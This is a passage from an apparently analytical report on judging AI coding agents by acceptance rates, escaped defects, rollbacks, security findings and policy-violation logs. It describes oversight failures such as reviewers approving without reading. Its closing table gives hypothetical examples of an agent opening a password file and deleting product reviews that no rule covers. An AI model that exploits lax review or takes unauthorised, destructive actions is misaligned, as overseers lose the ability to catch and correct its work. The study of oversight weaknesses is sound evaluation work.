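An acceptance rate counts all 30 fixes as successes. The true failure rate may be lower than this sample suggests, because the researchers chose fixes they could run in isolation, which favours small changes whose gains easily vanish. It is also harder to judge a speed improvement by reading the code than to judge a spelling correction. But the tests that came with the fixes gave reviewers little help. In 17 of the 28 cases where those tests ran on the old code, they also passed, so in those cases a pass was no evidence that the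 fix had improved anything.

### What rejections count

In the example above, 80 of every 98 proposals the careful team rejects are faulty. Public records are much messier. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected and 364 merged pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. Two people classified each pull request independently.

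Only 35.7% of the rejections were clear failures by the agent, shown for example by failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% had workflow causes. For example, someone had already fixed the problem, the request was only a trial, or it closed after a period of inactivity. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason for 61% of rejected performance fixes. An acceptance rate counts all of these rejections as the agent's failures.

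A merge also may not show who did the work. In Peralta and colleagues' sample, 15.4% of the merged requests had needed a reviewer's help. In half of these, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in the other half a reviewer changed the code directly. Reviewers commonly helped with missing tests, the settings for automatic checks or a project's own conventions, and less often with the core of the change. Another 79.1% were merged without visible feedback or repairs, which could mean that the work was good or that nobody read it. The rest were unclear.

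Other data suggest that people intervene more often. Qi and colleagues cite a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but people had to revise nearly half of those first.

Some agents need much more help than others. This table leaves out Claude Code because Peralta and colleagues' sample had only eight rejections and eight merges for it.

| Agent | Performance fixes accepted (Qi and colleagues) | Rejections that were clear agent failures (Peralta and colleagues) | Merges that needed a reviewer's help (Peralta and colleagues) |
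|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 73% | 48% | 1% |
| Copilot | 50% | 33% | 59% |
| Cursor | 42% | 68% | 3% |
| Devin | 30% | 24% | 23% |

Devin has the lowest acceptance rate of the four agents, but also the smallest share of rejections that were clearly its own fault. It closes its own requests after a week of inactivity, which accounts for 37 of its rejections in Qi and colleagues' data. In 26 of those, no human had written anything.

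A rough calculation shows how much acceptance rates can distort a ranking of agents. In the 9,799 pull requests from which Peralta and colleagues drew their sample, projects merged 71% of Codex's requests and 54% of Devin's. If the sample's proportions hold for the whole set, clear failures made up about 14% of Codex's requests and 11% of Devin's. Counting unexplained rejections as failures raises these figures to about 24% and 25%. Either way, the gap in failures is much smaller than the 17-point gap in acceptance, even before allowing for the different tasks people give the two agents.

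### Approving without reading

Reviewers can become careless in at least two ways. Approval fatigue builds up over a day of requests. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it, can affect even the first request of the day. An agent's good record probably makes this bias worse, because checking seems less necessary.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reported earlier from Anthropic's data. The agent may have improved, or the prompts may now cover safer commands, so the rise doesn't prove that people now read the prompts less.

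A test with known dangerous commands reveals more. Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

Fatigue may explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why testers missed five out of six dangerous commands at the start. They may not have recognised the danger, or they may have trusted the agent's judgement. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to argue for letting the classifier decide by default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

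If reviewers' attention to proposals declined in the same way, the acceptance rate of the agent in the earlier example would rise during the day from 96.5% with fresh reviewers to 97.7% with tired ones, even though its work stayed the same.

Acceptance also depends on what people have to approve. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users accept 61% of the plans it proposes and 97% of its permission prompts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex, but a plan may also contain more to disagree with than a command that lists files. Under either explanation, an organisation could raise an agent's acceptance rate just by having it ask about smaller steps.

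Many experienced users stop approving individual steps. The Decoder reports that in a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February, new users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Notes on the study at jc-aiwiki put the figure above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users may still be monitoring the agent, because the rate at which users interrupted it also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as letting the agent work but stepping in when something seems unusual.

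A trust score should treat an automatic approval as a missing decision. If automatic approvals counted as acceptance, an agent would have a nearly perfect acceptance rate as soon as its user turned them on. In sessions with automatic approval, an interruption by the user is the closest thing to a rejection.

People can also merge code without reading it. Qi and colleagues found 306 fixes that were merged by the same person who ran the agent. In 209 cases the merge took less than an hour, and 97% of these fast merges had no human comment. The lack of comments doesn't prove that people didn't check the code, since they may have watched the agent write it. But the owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that draws sound waves, took four minutes to merge a Codex fix that was supposed to save frequency data for reuse. The new code never stored the data, so the program still had to recalculate it.

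### Approving in under thirty seconds

Sato's draft uses the speed of an approval to judge the agent. When an agent asks a person to decide something and the person approves, the agent's score for asking at the right moments goes up. If the approval takes less than 30 seconds (a default that operators can change), the score goes down a little, because the draft assumes the question was trivial.

A reviewer may approve a request quickly because she has not read it. Suppose a travel agent's AI asks whether to cancel a customer's non-refundable flight. The reviewer, on her sixtieth request of the day, clicks "approve" after four seconds. The AI loses points for a question it was right to ask. If she had left the request open while away from her desk, the AI would have gained points for the same question. In the draft's worked example, this score depends on three requests, so a single click can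 change it a lot.

Another part of the draft encourages fast approvals. Each request comes with the agent's scores, which Sato describes as "a signal the human can act on in seconds". A reviewer who approves within seconds because the scores are high will lower the agent's score. If she takes 40 seconds and approves mainly for the same reason, she will raise it, and the old score will have helped produce the new one. Hiding the scores until she has made a first decision would make her approval more independent, but it would also withhold information that might help her.

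A safer rule would treat a fast approval as neutral for the agent, as Sato already does when the rules require a human decision. The approval time can then serve as evidence about the reviewer, although speed alone doesn't distinguish an expert from someone who isn't looking. The organisation can tell them apart with a seeded test, slipping in a request that anyone reading it would refuse. An expert can refuse it in four seconds, while a reviewer who approves it has probably stopped reading.

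### When acceptance is good evidence

Human acceptance takes almost no extra effort to record, because people have to decide whether to accept the work anyway. It also comes early. Half of the merged performance fixes were merged within 1.2 hours, whereas a fault in released software may take weeks to surface.

Acceptance can also show whether a change fits the project, which tests often miss. In the GitButler project, Copilot added a component that stored a user's name and email address for 30 seconds to avoid fetching them repeatedly. Its test checked that the component stored the name. The maintainer closed the request because the project already had a system for this. In another project, Thoth, Copilot cut a module's load time from about 170 to 13 milliseconds by postponing part of the work. The maintainer replied that every session would need that part anyway, so postponing it wasn't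 worth the change.

Reviewers fairly often draw on this kind of knowledge. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the proposed change. For example, a reviewer of an agent's documentation edit pointed out that people more commonly used a different function, which the agent hadn't touched. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's automatic method misses many such references. But this knowledge affects acceptance only if someone reviews the change. Farrag cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which the typical pull request had no comments on its code, whether an agent or a person wrote it.

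Acceptance is most informative when someone other than the agent's operator decides whether to accept the work, and when the organisation records edits and reasons for rejection. Acceptance is better for tracking one agent over time than for comparing agents in different teams. If the same reviewers suddenly reject twice as much of the same kind of work, the agent has probably changed.

Above all, the organisation needs to know how good its reviewers are. Seeded tests can estimate the share of faulty proposals they catch, c, and the share of good ones they wrongly reject, r. If A is the acceptance rate, the formula from the two-team example then gives the share of faulty proposals:

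f = (1 − r − A) / (c − r).

The corrected fault rate is (0.98 − 0.902) / 0.78, or 10%, for the careful team and (0.98 − 0.962) / 0.18, also 10%, for the careless team. The correction gives the same fault rate from two different acceptance rates, provided that the seeded faults are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

The formula can't fully make up for careless reviewing. If the measured acceptance rate is off by one percentage point, the estimated fault rate is off by 1.3 points with the careful team and 5.6 with the careless one. If reviewers reject faulty and good proposals at the same rate, c − r is zero and the formula can't give an estimate, because their decisions contain no information about the agent's faults.

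## Escaped defects and rollbacks

A fault that reviewers and tests miss can still enter an agent's record later, when somebody runs into it. In one respect, such escaped defects are better evidence than approvals, because people find them by using the work instead of reading it. But the record contains only the faults that someone noticed, reported and traced to the agent.

### Three rates

Over three months, the online shop merges 200 of its agent's pull requests and releases them in 50 deployments. Tests and reviewers catch 90 faults in the agent's work, and customers and staff find another 10 after release. Four deployments go so badly that engineers have to step in immediately.

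| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defect escape rate | Defects found after release ÷ all defects found so far | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |
| Escaped defects per unit of work | Defects found after release ÷ merged pull requests | 10 ÷ 200 = 5 per 100 |
| Change failure rate | Deployments that need immediate intervention ÷ all deployments | 4 ÷ 50 = 8% |

The change failure rate, also called the change fail rate, is one of the DORA metrics. Harvey defines it in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* as the share of deployments that require immediate intervention, usually a rollback or a quick repair known as a hotfix. According to Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics*, DORA's researchers came to see this rate as a proxy for how much work a team has to redo. In 2024 they added a deployment rework rate, the share of deployments that were unplanned responses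 to an incident. The CD Foundation gives the example of a team with three unplanned deployments out of ten, a rework rate of 30%, and adds that the team's change failure rate may already capture the same problem. Because a hotfix is an unplanned deployment, a trust score that used both rates would often penalise an agent twice for one fault.

Both rates count deployments, not pull requests. The shop's average deployment contains four of the agent's pull requests, so one faulty pull request can put all four in a failed deployment. If deployments also included colleagues' changes, the agent's rate would depend on their work too. Harvey recommends measuring one application at a time and warns that comparing very different applications can be misleading. This warning also applies to comparing agents that work on different applications.

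### A better agent with a worse rate

A second agent also has 200 merged pull requests. Tests and reviewers catch 10 faults in its work, and 5 escape. Its defect escape rate is 33%, against 10% for the first agent, even though half as many of its faults reached customers. Counting escaped defects per 100 pull requests ranks the agents correctly, with 2.5 for the second agent and 5 for the first.

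The escape rate is misleading because its denominator includes the faults that the checks catch. If the first agent made half as many faults of every kind, the checks would catch 45 and miss 5, and its rate would still be 10%. If it instead ran the shop's tests before opening a pull request, and repaired 80 faults that the checks would otherwise have caught, the checks would catch 10 and still miss 10. Its rate would rise to 50%, even though it had saved the reviewers a lot of work and customers noticed no difference.

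The escape rate reasonably measures the shop's tests and reviewers. To measure the agent, the shop should count escaped defects per unit of work, but then it has to choose the unit.

Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, studied 1,210 merged pull requests in which agents fixed bugs in Python projects. They ran SonarQube, a program that scans code for known bad patterns, before and after each fix and compared the results to identify the issues that the fix introduced.

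| Agent | Merged fixes | Fixes with a new issue | New issues per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 949 | 13.2% | 0.5 |
| Copilot | 106 | 20.8% | 2.2 |
| Devin | 100 | 26.0% | 1.0 |
| Cursor | 40 | 22.5% | 8.3 |
| Claude Code | 15 | 53.3% | 4.6 |

Devin's fixes introduced issues more often than Copilot's, but Devin averaged fewer issues per fix. Cursor had the highest average, but one fix accounted for 233 of its 331 issues, and most of its fixes had none. Larger changes had more issues, and when Cynthia and colleagues divided the issues by the number of changed lines, they found no statistically significant difference between the agents, though Cursor's median was still higher.

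Dividing by lines also favors agents that write more code than they need. An agent that writes 200 lines where 20 would do, with the same number of faults, has a tenth of the fault density, though the extra 180 lines don't benefit the shop's customers. Counting faults per completed task of a similar kind is probably fairer, if the shop can tell which tasks are similar.

These issues also aren't escaped defects. Of the 1,190 that SonarQube reported, 1,059 were "code smells", such as repeated text or functions that are hard to follow, and only 48 were bugs. Nearly half of the bugs were function calls with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a program when it reaches that line. Cynthia and colleagues conclude that a merge is not a reliable sign of quality, and their data support that. But they didn't observe whether any of these issues caused problems in use, and they had no matching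 sample of fixes written by people.

### Faults that have not surfaced yet

If an agent's work contains 100 defects and the checks catch 60, the other 40 escape. A month after release, users may have run into 10 of those 40. The team then knows of 70 defects, 10 of which escaped, so it calculates an escape rate of 14%, although the true rate is 40%.

The measured rate will climb over the following months even if the agent does no more work. Counting per pull request doesn't avoid this, because 30 of the escaped defects are still missing from the numerator. The delay in finding defects also favours an agent whose output is growing, because much of its work is too new for its faults to have appeared.

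The remedy is to compare changes over the same length of time after merging. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for repairs within 30 days of each merge and excluded every merge they could not follow for the full 30 days. This rule removed 67 of their 130 pull requests by Claude Code, but without it the newest work would have appeared to need the fewest repairs.

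Half of the repairs counted in the study came in the first week. The study couldn't count repairs made after a month, so a month may still be too short. For example, a fault in the shop's annual tax report may take a year to appear.

Some faults may never enter the record. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged performance fixes and found that nine either brought no significant gain or made the code slower. Few customers would report a page that loads no faster than before or takes slightly longer. Qi and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Chen and Shang, in which 19.6% of the changes to Hadoop and 67.4% of those to RxJava, both large projects, made something significantly slower. That study predates coding agents, so people's records leave out such faults too.

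Escaped defects take a long time to appear, and the number of faults caught before release is a poor early estimate of them. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *A Critique of Software Defect Prediction Models*, explain that the number of faults testers find depends on how many there are and on how hard the testers look, so a low number can mean good code or poor testing. Suppose two agents each introduce 20 faults, and the first team's tests catch 80% of them while the second team's catch 20%. The teams find 16 and 4 faults before release. The second agent has the better test results, but it releases 16 faults to users, compared with the first agent's 4.

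The amount of trouble a change gave before it was merged may be a better early sign. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that a pull request with ten times as many commits (saved sets of changes) as another in the same project had 6.1 times the odds of needing a repair later. Large and difficult tasks take more commits, so the number of commits may reflect the task as much as the agent.

### Estimating what nobody found

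Two independent reviews of the same work can be used to estimate how many defects both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and count the marked ones in the next catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 defects in a batch of the agent's work and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The first reviewer found 10 of the second one's 15, or two thirds. If she also found two thirds of all the defects, her 20 imply a total of 30. In general, if the reviewers find a and b defects, with m in common, then

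estimated total = a × b / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different defects, so about 5 are still unseen. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If they had 9 defects in common instead of 10, the estimate would be about 7 unseen defects, and with 11 it would be about 3.

The method assumes that one reviewer finding a defect doesn't change the chance that the other finds it too. Two similar language models would probably break this assumption, because they tend to find and miss the same defects. If the work has 30 defects and the models find 20 and 15, with 14 in common, the formula estimates a total of 21.4. The models have found 21 between them, so almost no defects seem to remain when there are still 9. Using the agent's own model as a reviewer is likely to make this underestimate worse.

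*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) provides some evidence that even models from different developers share errors. Three models classified the purpose of 618 commits. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models agreed with each other at 0.84 but with a human's labels at only about 0.7. All three gave the same answer for 521 commits, and 14% of those answers differed from the human's. Some of the differences are surely the human's mistakes, and classifying commits is not the same as finding defects, but unanimous agreement among models is clearly weaker evidence than it looks.

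Reviewers who are too different make the estimate too high. A scanner that finds mostly coding slips and a person who finds mostly misunderstood requirements might have only 4 defects in common, which would give an estimated total of 75. The method works best on a random sample of merged work, with reviewers who can each find most kinds of defect but don't think alike. Even then, the estimate leaves out any defect that neither reviewer could have recognised.

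### Which change caused the fault

When someone finds a defect, the organization has to decide whose record it belongs in. Researchers usually work backward from the repair. A common method, the SZZ algorithm, finds the previous commit that modified the lines the repair changed.

Tracing a bug to the last commit that changed the faulty line can identify the wrong commit. If a developer wrote a wrong tax formula two years ago and the agent renamed a variable in the same line last week, the method counts the bug against the agent. If the bug is a missing check, there may be no faulty line to trace. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which tracing by line identified the commit that introduced a piece of code in only 75% to 91% of cases. Up to 15% of bug fixes also contain unrelated changes, and tracing the lines in those changes can lead to commits that had nothing to do with the bug.

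It is also hard to tell which later changes are repairs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues first looked for any later pull request that was labeled as a fix and edited a file the agent had changed. By that test, 22.9% of the agents' merged pull requests needed a fix within 30 days. Then people and a language model checked whether each fix corrected the agent's work, and the figure fell to 4.5%. A trust score based on the automatic test would include about five times as many defects as the checks confirmed.

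Classifying commits by keywords in their messages is also unreliable. In one project, a commit titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" changed the layout of 128 lines that Devin had written. Rahman and colleagues' keyword rules counted this as a defect repair because the message began with "fix:". In an earlier study of the same projects, a rule meant to catch the word "auth", for authentication, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits, which made agents' code appear to need much more preventive maintenance than people's.

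Several defects can also have one cause. Jarmak describes a planning error that led to four visible defects. Counting all four is right for measuring the harm to customers, but counting them as one is better for estimating how often the agent plans badly.

### Agent, prompter or reviewer

Even when the shop knows which change caused a fault, it may not know who made the mistake. Suppose the prices in Norway leave out tax because the product manager told the agent to show net prices outside the European Union. The agent did what she asked, and a reviewer who knew the Norwegian rules approved the change.

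Legal responsibility for a fault is separate from what the fault shows about the agent. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Treude which found that the agents' terms of service consistently make the human user legally responsible for the code. So the shop can't shift that responsibility to the agent, but it can still lower the agent's score if the fault suggests that future faults are more likely.

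Changing one thing at a time can help show whether the instruction or the agent caused the wrong prices. If the agent gets the prices right after somebody rewrites the instruction clearly, the instruction was probably at fault. If it still gets them wrong, the error belongs in the agent's record. The agent also shares the fault if it should have noticed the contradiction with the tax rules and asked about it, at least if the shop relies on it to ask. The reviewer's miss belongs in a separate record of how many faults reviewers catch, because otherwise the agent's score would improve whenever the shop hired better reviewers.

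Public data rarely allow such an analysis, and may not even show who wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues report an audit of 325 merged pull requests that a widely used dataset attributes to agents. The agent had made substantial changes in 89% of them, but both the agent and a person had done so in 22% of all 325. Another 6% were a person's work.

Knowing who repaired a fault doesn't reliably show who caused it. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data on repairs to agents' work, the agent that did the original work also opened the repair in 70% of cases. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 88% of all later changes to agents' code. The two figures are compatible because most later changes aren't repairs. Neither figure shows whether the agent noticed the problem itself or a person told it to fix it.

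### Do agents' changes need more repairs?

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merged pull requests by agents and people over the same months. Within 30 days, 3.7% of the agents' pull requests needed a verified repair, compared with 2.3% of those by people. In projects that had both, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

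The gap could mean that agents make more faults, or that teams with agents repair more of the faults they find because handing a small repair to an agent takes little effort. Both groups may have many faults that nobody repaired. The rates were about 4 and 2 in 100 merges in data from the first half of 2025, so the gap is a weak basis for judging a current agent.

Other researchers have measured how long agents' code survives in a project before someone changes or deletes it. Some found that it lasts longer than people's code, some that it lasts about as long, and some that people change it sooner. Rahman and colleagues investigated how much of this disagreement comes from how researchers measure survival.

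The researchers analysed 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests across 215 projects in 88 ways. The analyses differed in choices such as how to follow a line when it moves, whether to count each line or each pull request once, and whether to compare code only within the same project.

Copied code shows why these choices matter. In the earlier study of the same lines, about a third of the people's lines were in folders for third-party or automatically generated code, compared with under 4% of the agents'. A single update can replace a whole folder of this kind. Later commits had changed 50% of the people's lines when these folders were included, but 30% when they were left out. The figure for agents was about 23% either way, so agents' code could look slightly or much more durable depending on what people had copied into their projects.

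Whether Devin's code appeared to change sooner than people's depended on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. A developer who reformats a folder may change 500 of Devin's lines at once, and treating these as 500 independent events makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses that treated lines as independent found that Devin's code changed sooner. When the researchers allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, only 3 did, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. When they compared code only within projects, they found no difference.

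Code from the other agents, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than people's code. The choices changed the size of this difference but rarely its direction. This is some evidence against the fear that agents fill projects with code that people soon have to replace.

How long code survives is a poor measure of defects. After correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that only about one in four later changes repaired a defect, for both agents' and people's code. The rest added features, tidied the code or adapted it to something new. Code can also last because nobody uses it, and working code can be removed because it was only needed briefly, such as a banner for a weekend sale. An agent's code could therefore need more repairs in its first month, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, and still last as long as anyone else's.

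### Rollbacks

A rollback shows that people decided to undo a change. First, someone has to notice a problem, and the team has to be able to undo the change and prefer that to repairing it. Teams differ in all three respects. The shop can restore yesterday's website with one click. The team that makes its phone app can't take back a version that customers have already installed, so it fixes forward, which means releasing a repair on top of the faulty version. The same fault can therefore add a rollback to the website agent's record but not to the app agent's.

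If a trust score counted only rollbacks, an agent would score better by working where changes are hard to undo. DORA's change fail rate reduces this problem because it counts hotfixes as well as rollbacks.

A count of rollbacks also misses errors that can't be undone, which can do more harm. On Monday, the shop's agent releases a change that breaks the payment button. An alarm goes off after two minutes, the system restores the previous version, and five customers have to try again. On Tuesday, another agent emails 3,000 customers a discount code that the shop never meant to offer. The shop can't recall the emails and has to honour the code, but only the first agent has a rollback in its record.

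The first rollback is partly good news, since the alarm and the restoration both worked. The shop should record how long it took to notice the problem, how long it took to restore service, and how many people the error affected. It should count harmful actions that nobody could undo separately, because they include the worst errors. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the main data and the data meant for recovery. If both were deleted, the team would have nothing to roll back to, and a count of successful rollbacks would miss the incident. How much autonomy an agent should have therefore also depends on whether its actions can be undone.

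### Twice the output and a flat revert rate

The best recent evidence on reverts (rollbacks of code changes) comes from one company that adopted coding tools on a large scale. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

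Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. This is more reassuring because the company had also relaxed its reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. If the weaker checks had let through many more bad changes, reverts should have risen faster than output.

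But customers are affected by the number of failures, which can grow with the number of pull requests even if the share that fail stays flat. He and colleagues estimate that AI use led developers to open 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts.

The revert share also doesn't connect a revert with the change it undoes. If Anna merges faulty code and Ben reverts it, the revert appears among Ben's pull requests. After the mandate, pull requests with the AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts than other pull requests. This result describes who or what writes reverts, and doesn't show that people revert AI-written code less often.

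He and colleagues also looked for repairs. In the two weeks after a developer merged an AI-written pull request, that developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. They call this evidence only suggestive, because they couldn't see whether the fix touched the same files and because a colleague might have made the repair. Over the whole period, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests in general. These fixes may have repaired both new faults and old ones that nobody had time for before.

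He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but that they can't rule out some harm to quality. That seems right. Developers may have used AI for the safer changes, and neither reverts nor quick repairs capture faults that take a year to appear or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. For a trust score, the study supports using a jump in reverts as an alarm, but not treating a flat revert rate as proof that an agent's work is good.

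### Losing points for correcting a mistake

Sato's draft turns reversals into one of its five scores, which it calls precision. The formula divides the share of the agent's steps that undo an earlier step by a threshold, which is 5% unless the operator changes it:

precision = 1 − min(1, share of reversing steps / 0.05).

A travel-booking agent that takes 200 steps and never reverses one scores 1. With 4 reversals, or 2% of its steps, it scores 0.6. With 10 or more it scores 0, so an agent that reverses 5% of its steps gets the same score as one that reverses 25%.

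A more serious problem is that the formula counts corrections instead of mistakes. Two agents might each book the wrong date 10 times in 200 steps. If one notices every mistake, cancels and rebooks, its precision is 0, while an agent that notices none of them has a precision of 1. Sato recommends choosing the agent with the highest precision for work that is expensive to undo, which in this case would be the agent that corrected none of its mistakes.

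Other parts of the draft might not catch the error. Its effectiveness score depends on whether sessions end with the goal achieved, and a session could count as achieving its goal if the system checks only that a booking exists. The draft lets people exempt reversals with outside causes, such as a storm that cancels a flight, but has no exemption for an agent that corrects itself.

The agent doesn't need to know its score for this to have an effect. An operator who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the best precision may choose one that makes the agent less willing to go back and fix things. The draft recommends a promotion only when every dimension reaches its threshold, so the careful agent would also stay at its current level of authority.

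Reversals still contain useful information. Cancelling a booking can cost money, and an agent that needs two attempts at everything has a problem even if it always succeeds eventually. A fairer score would count a mistake the same whether or not the agent undid it, then give credit for correcting it before it harmed anyone. The operator would also have to find the uncorrected mistakes, for example by checking a random sample of the bookings that the agent never went back to.

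## Security findings and policy violations

Unlike a wrong price, which a customer may report, a security hole can go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. An agent can also read a file it shouldn't without any visible effect on the shop. To detect both kinds of fault, the shop relies on scanners, tests, reviewers and software that checks each action against the rules. The agent's record counts the faults they report, which can be far more or far fewer than the agent committed.

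### What each detector sees

A static scanner reads code without running it and looks for risky patterns, such as the shop's line that pastes a customer's search text into a database query. A simple scanner might flag the same line even if the text came from a fixed list of colours that no attacker could change. It would probably miss a page that shows any order to anyone who types the order's number into the address bar. The page lacks a check that the order belongs to the person asking, but every line may look normal, and nothing in the code shows that the shop requires that check.

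A security test runs the program and attacks it, for example by requesting somebody else's order. If the test is good, its result is stronger evidence than a matched pattern, but it covers only the attacks that somebody thought of. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of security tests, many of which inspected the text of the code instead of its behaviour, so a program could sometimes pass by including the right comments.

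Human reviewers can notice a missing check if they think of it. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them do security-related tasks with an AI assistant. None mentioned security in their first prompt, even those who had just explained the relevant risks in the interview. They left security to the review, where they also faced time pressure, and they trusted routine code and security-critical code about equally. Bappy and colleagues also cite research by Johnson and colleagues in which developers misread scanners' warnings or lacked the context to judge how serious the warnings were. Many findings may therefore stay in an agent's record because nobody could tell whether they were real.

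### More scanning, more findings

In May, the shop's scanner reports 6 findings in the agent's work. In June, the shop adds a second scanner, and the two together report 21. The agent writes the same kind of code as before, but its record now looks three and a half times as bad. Another team's agent has no findings because that team doesn't scan its code.

A trust score gains little from recording whether an agent's software has any vulnerability at all. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 200 applications built mostly by AI, in which more than 90% had at least one vulnerability. A measure with so many failures can't separate careful agents from careless ones, and larger applications are more likely to fail it.

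To compare agents fairly, an organization needs to use the same scanner with the same rules for all of them. It should scan the code before and after each change, so that it doesn't blame the agent for existing problems, and rescan earlier work whenever the rules change. Someone also has to check at least a sample of the findings.

### Vulnerabilities in code that agents write alone

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) provides the largest comparison of this kind in real projects. The dataset, first released in April, contains sessions from developers who had installed an Entire.io tool that records their sessions with coding agents and identifies which committed lines the agent wrote. The September version covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories.

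Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, an open-source static scanner, on each repository before and after every commit. They counted a vulnerability as introduced if it appeared only after the commit, in a file the commit changed. In "vibe coding" sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code.

| Who wrote the code | Introduced per 1,000 added lines | Fixed per 1,000 added lines | Difference |
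|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| People and agent together | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Agent almost alone (vibe coding) | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the human-only rate. After subtracting fixes, code that people and agents wrote together did no worse than people's own code. This may be because people catch the agent's mistakes when they work on the code themselves, or because they choose different tasks when they leave everything to the agent.

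These are unconfirmed scanner findings, and a single rule produced 33% of them. The rule concerns GitHub Actions, ready-made steps that projects use to test and release software. It flags workflows that refer to a step by a version label, because whoever controls the label can later point it at different code. The risk is real, but three such labels in a 30-line workflow file amount to 100 findings per 1,000 lines. If agents set up more of these workflows than people do, this rule could explain much of the gap between them.

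The rate also depends on how many lines the commits add. Across all commits, it is 0.13, which is very close to the human-only rate. Vibe-coded commits can therefore contain at most about 6% of the added lines, although 41% of sessions were vibe coding. The other commits are probably much larger on average. Some may contain copied libraries, like those Rahman and colleagues found in people's code, and thousands of copied lines with few findings would lower the rate per line.

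The developers were also early users of a new tool, and 16% of the sessions came from Entire.io's own repository. The study is a good reason to check more carefully what an agent writes alone, but it doesn't show that giving the same task to an agent would make the result 3.8 times less secure.

### Code that works and code that is secure

Benchmarks can give every agent the same task and test whether the result both works and withstands attack. For example, a program that imports documents might handle every ordinary archive correctly but let a specially made one write files outside its folder. Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the code where each vulnerability had been and asked agents to rewrite it, at three scales ranging from single functions to much of a project's source code. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning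 security.

The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. So each agent delivered working code with a security hole in at least 48% of the tasks. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because every task recreates a place where a vulnerability had already occurred, and the selection favoured difficult cases. But the task prompts don't mention security, which is realistic given how the engineers in Bappy and colleagues' study wrote their prompts.

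An agent can pass more functional and security tests than an older one and still produce more code that works but is insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of Python tasks. The agent that produced working code most often, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, did so on 57% of the tasks, but 79.3% of those solutions were insecure, or 45% of all tasks. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), OpenCode with GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests on 93% of SusVibes tasks and the security tests on 28%, so at least 64% of its tasks ended in working but insecure code. The comparison is rough because the two setups differ in more than the model. Still, reviewers who mainly check whether code works would accept far more of the newer agent's code, including more insecure code.

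Task success also doesn't reliably rank agents by security. In *SecureVibeBench* (2025), four agents each produced working code for roughly 40% of the tasks, but the secure share was around 9% for two and 14% for the other two.

A security score on its own has the opposite weakness. Wu and colleagues point out that an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test, so they count an attempt as successful only when its code passes both the functional and the security tests.

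### Four kinds of policy violation

A log of policy violations has a further problem, because it depends on the rules as well as the detector.

| Case | Example | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempt | The agent tries to open the password file and the system refuses | A blocked violation |
| Completed violation | The agent opens the password file | A completed violation, if a detector notices |
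| Harm that no rule covers | The agent deletes all product reviews older than two years to make pages load faster | Nothing |
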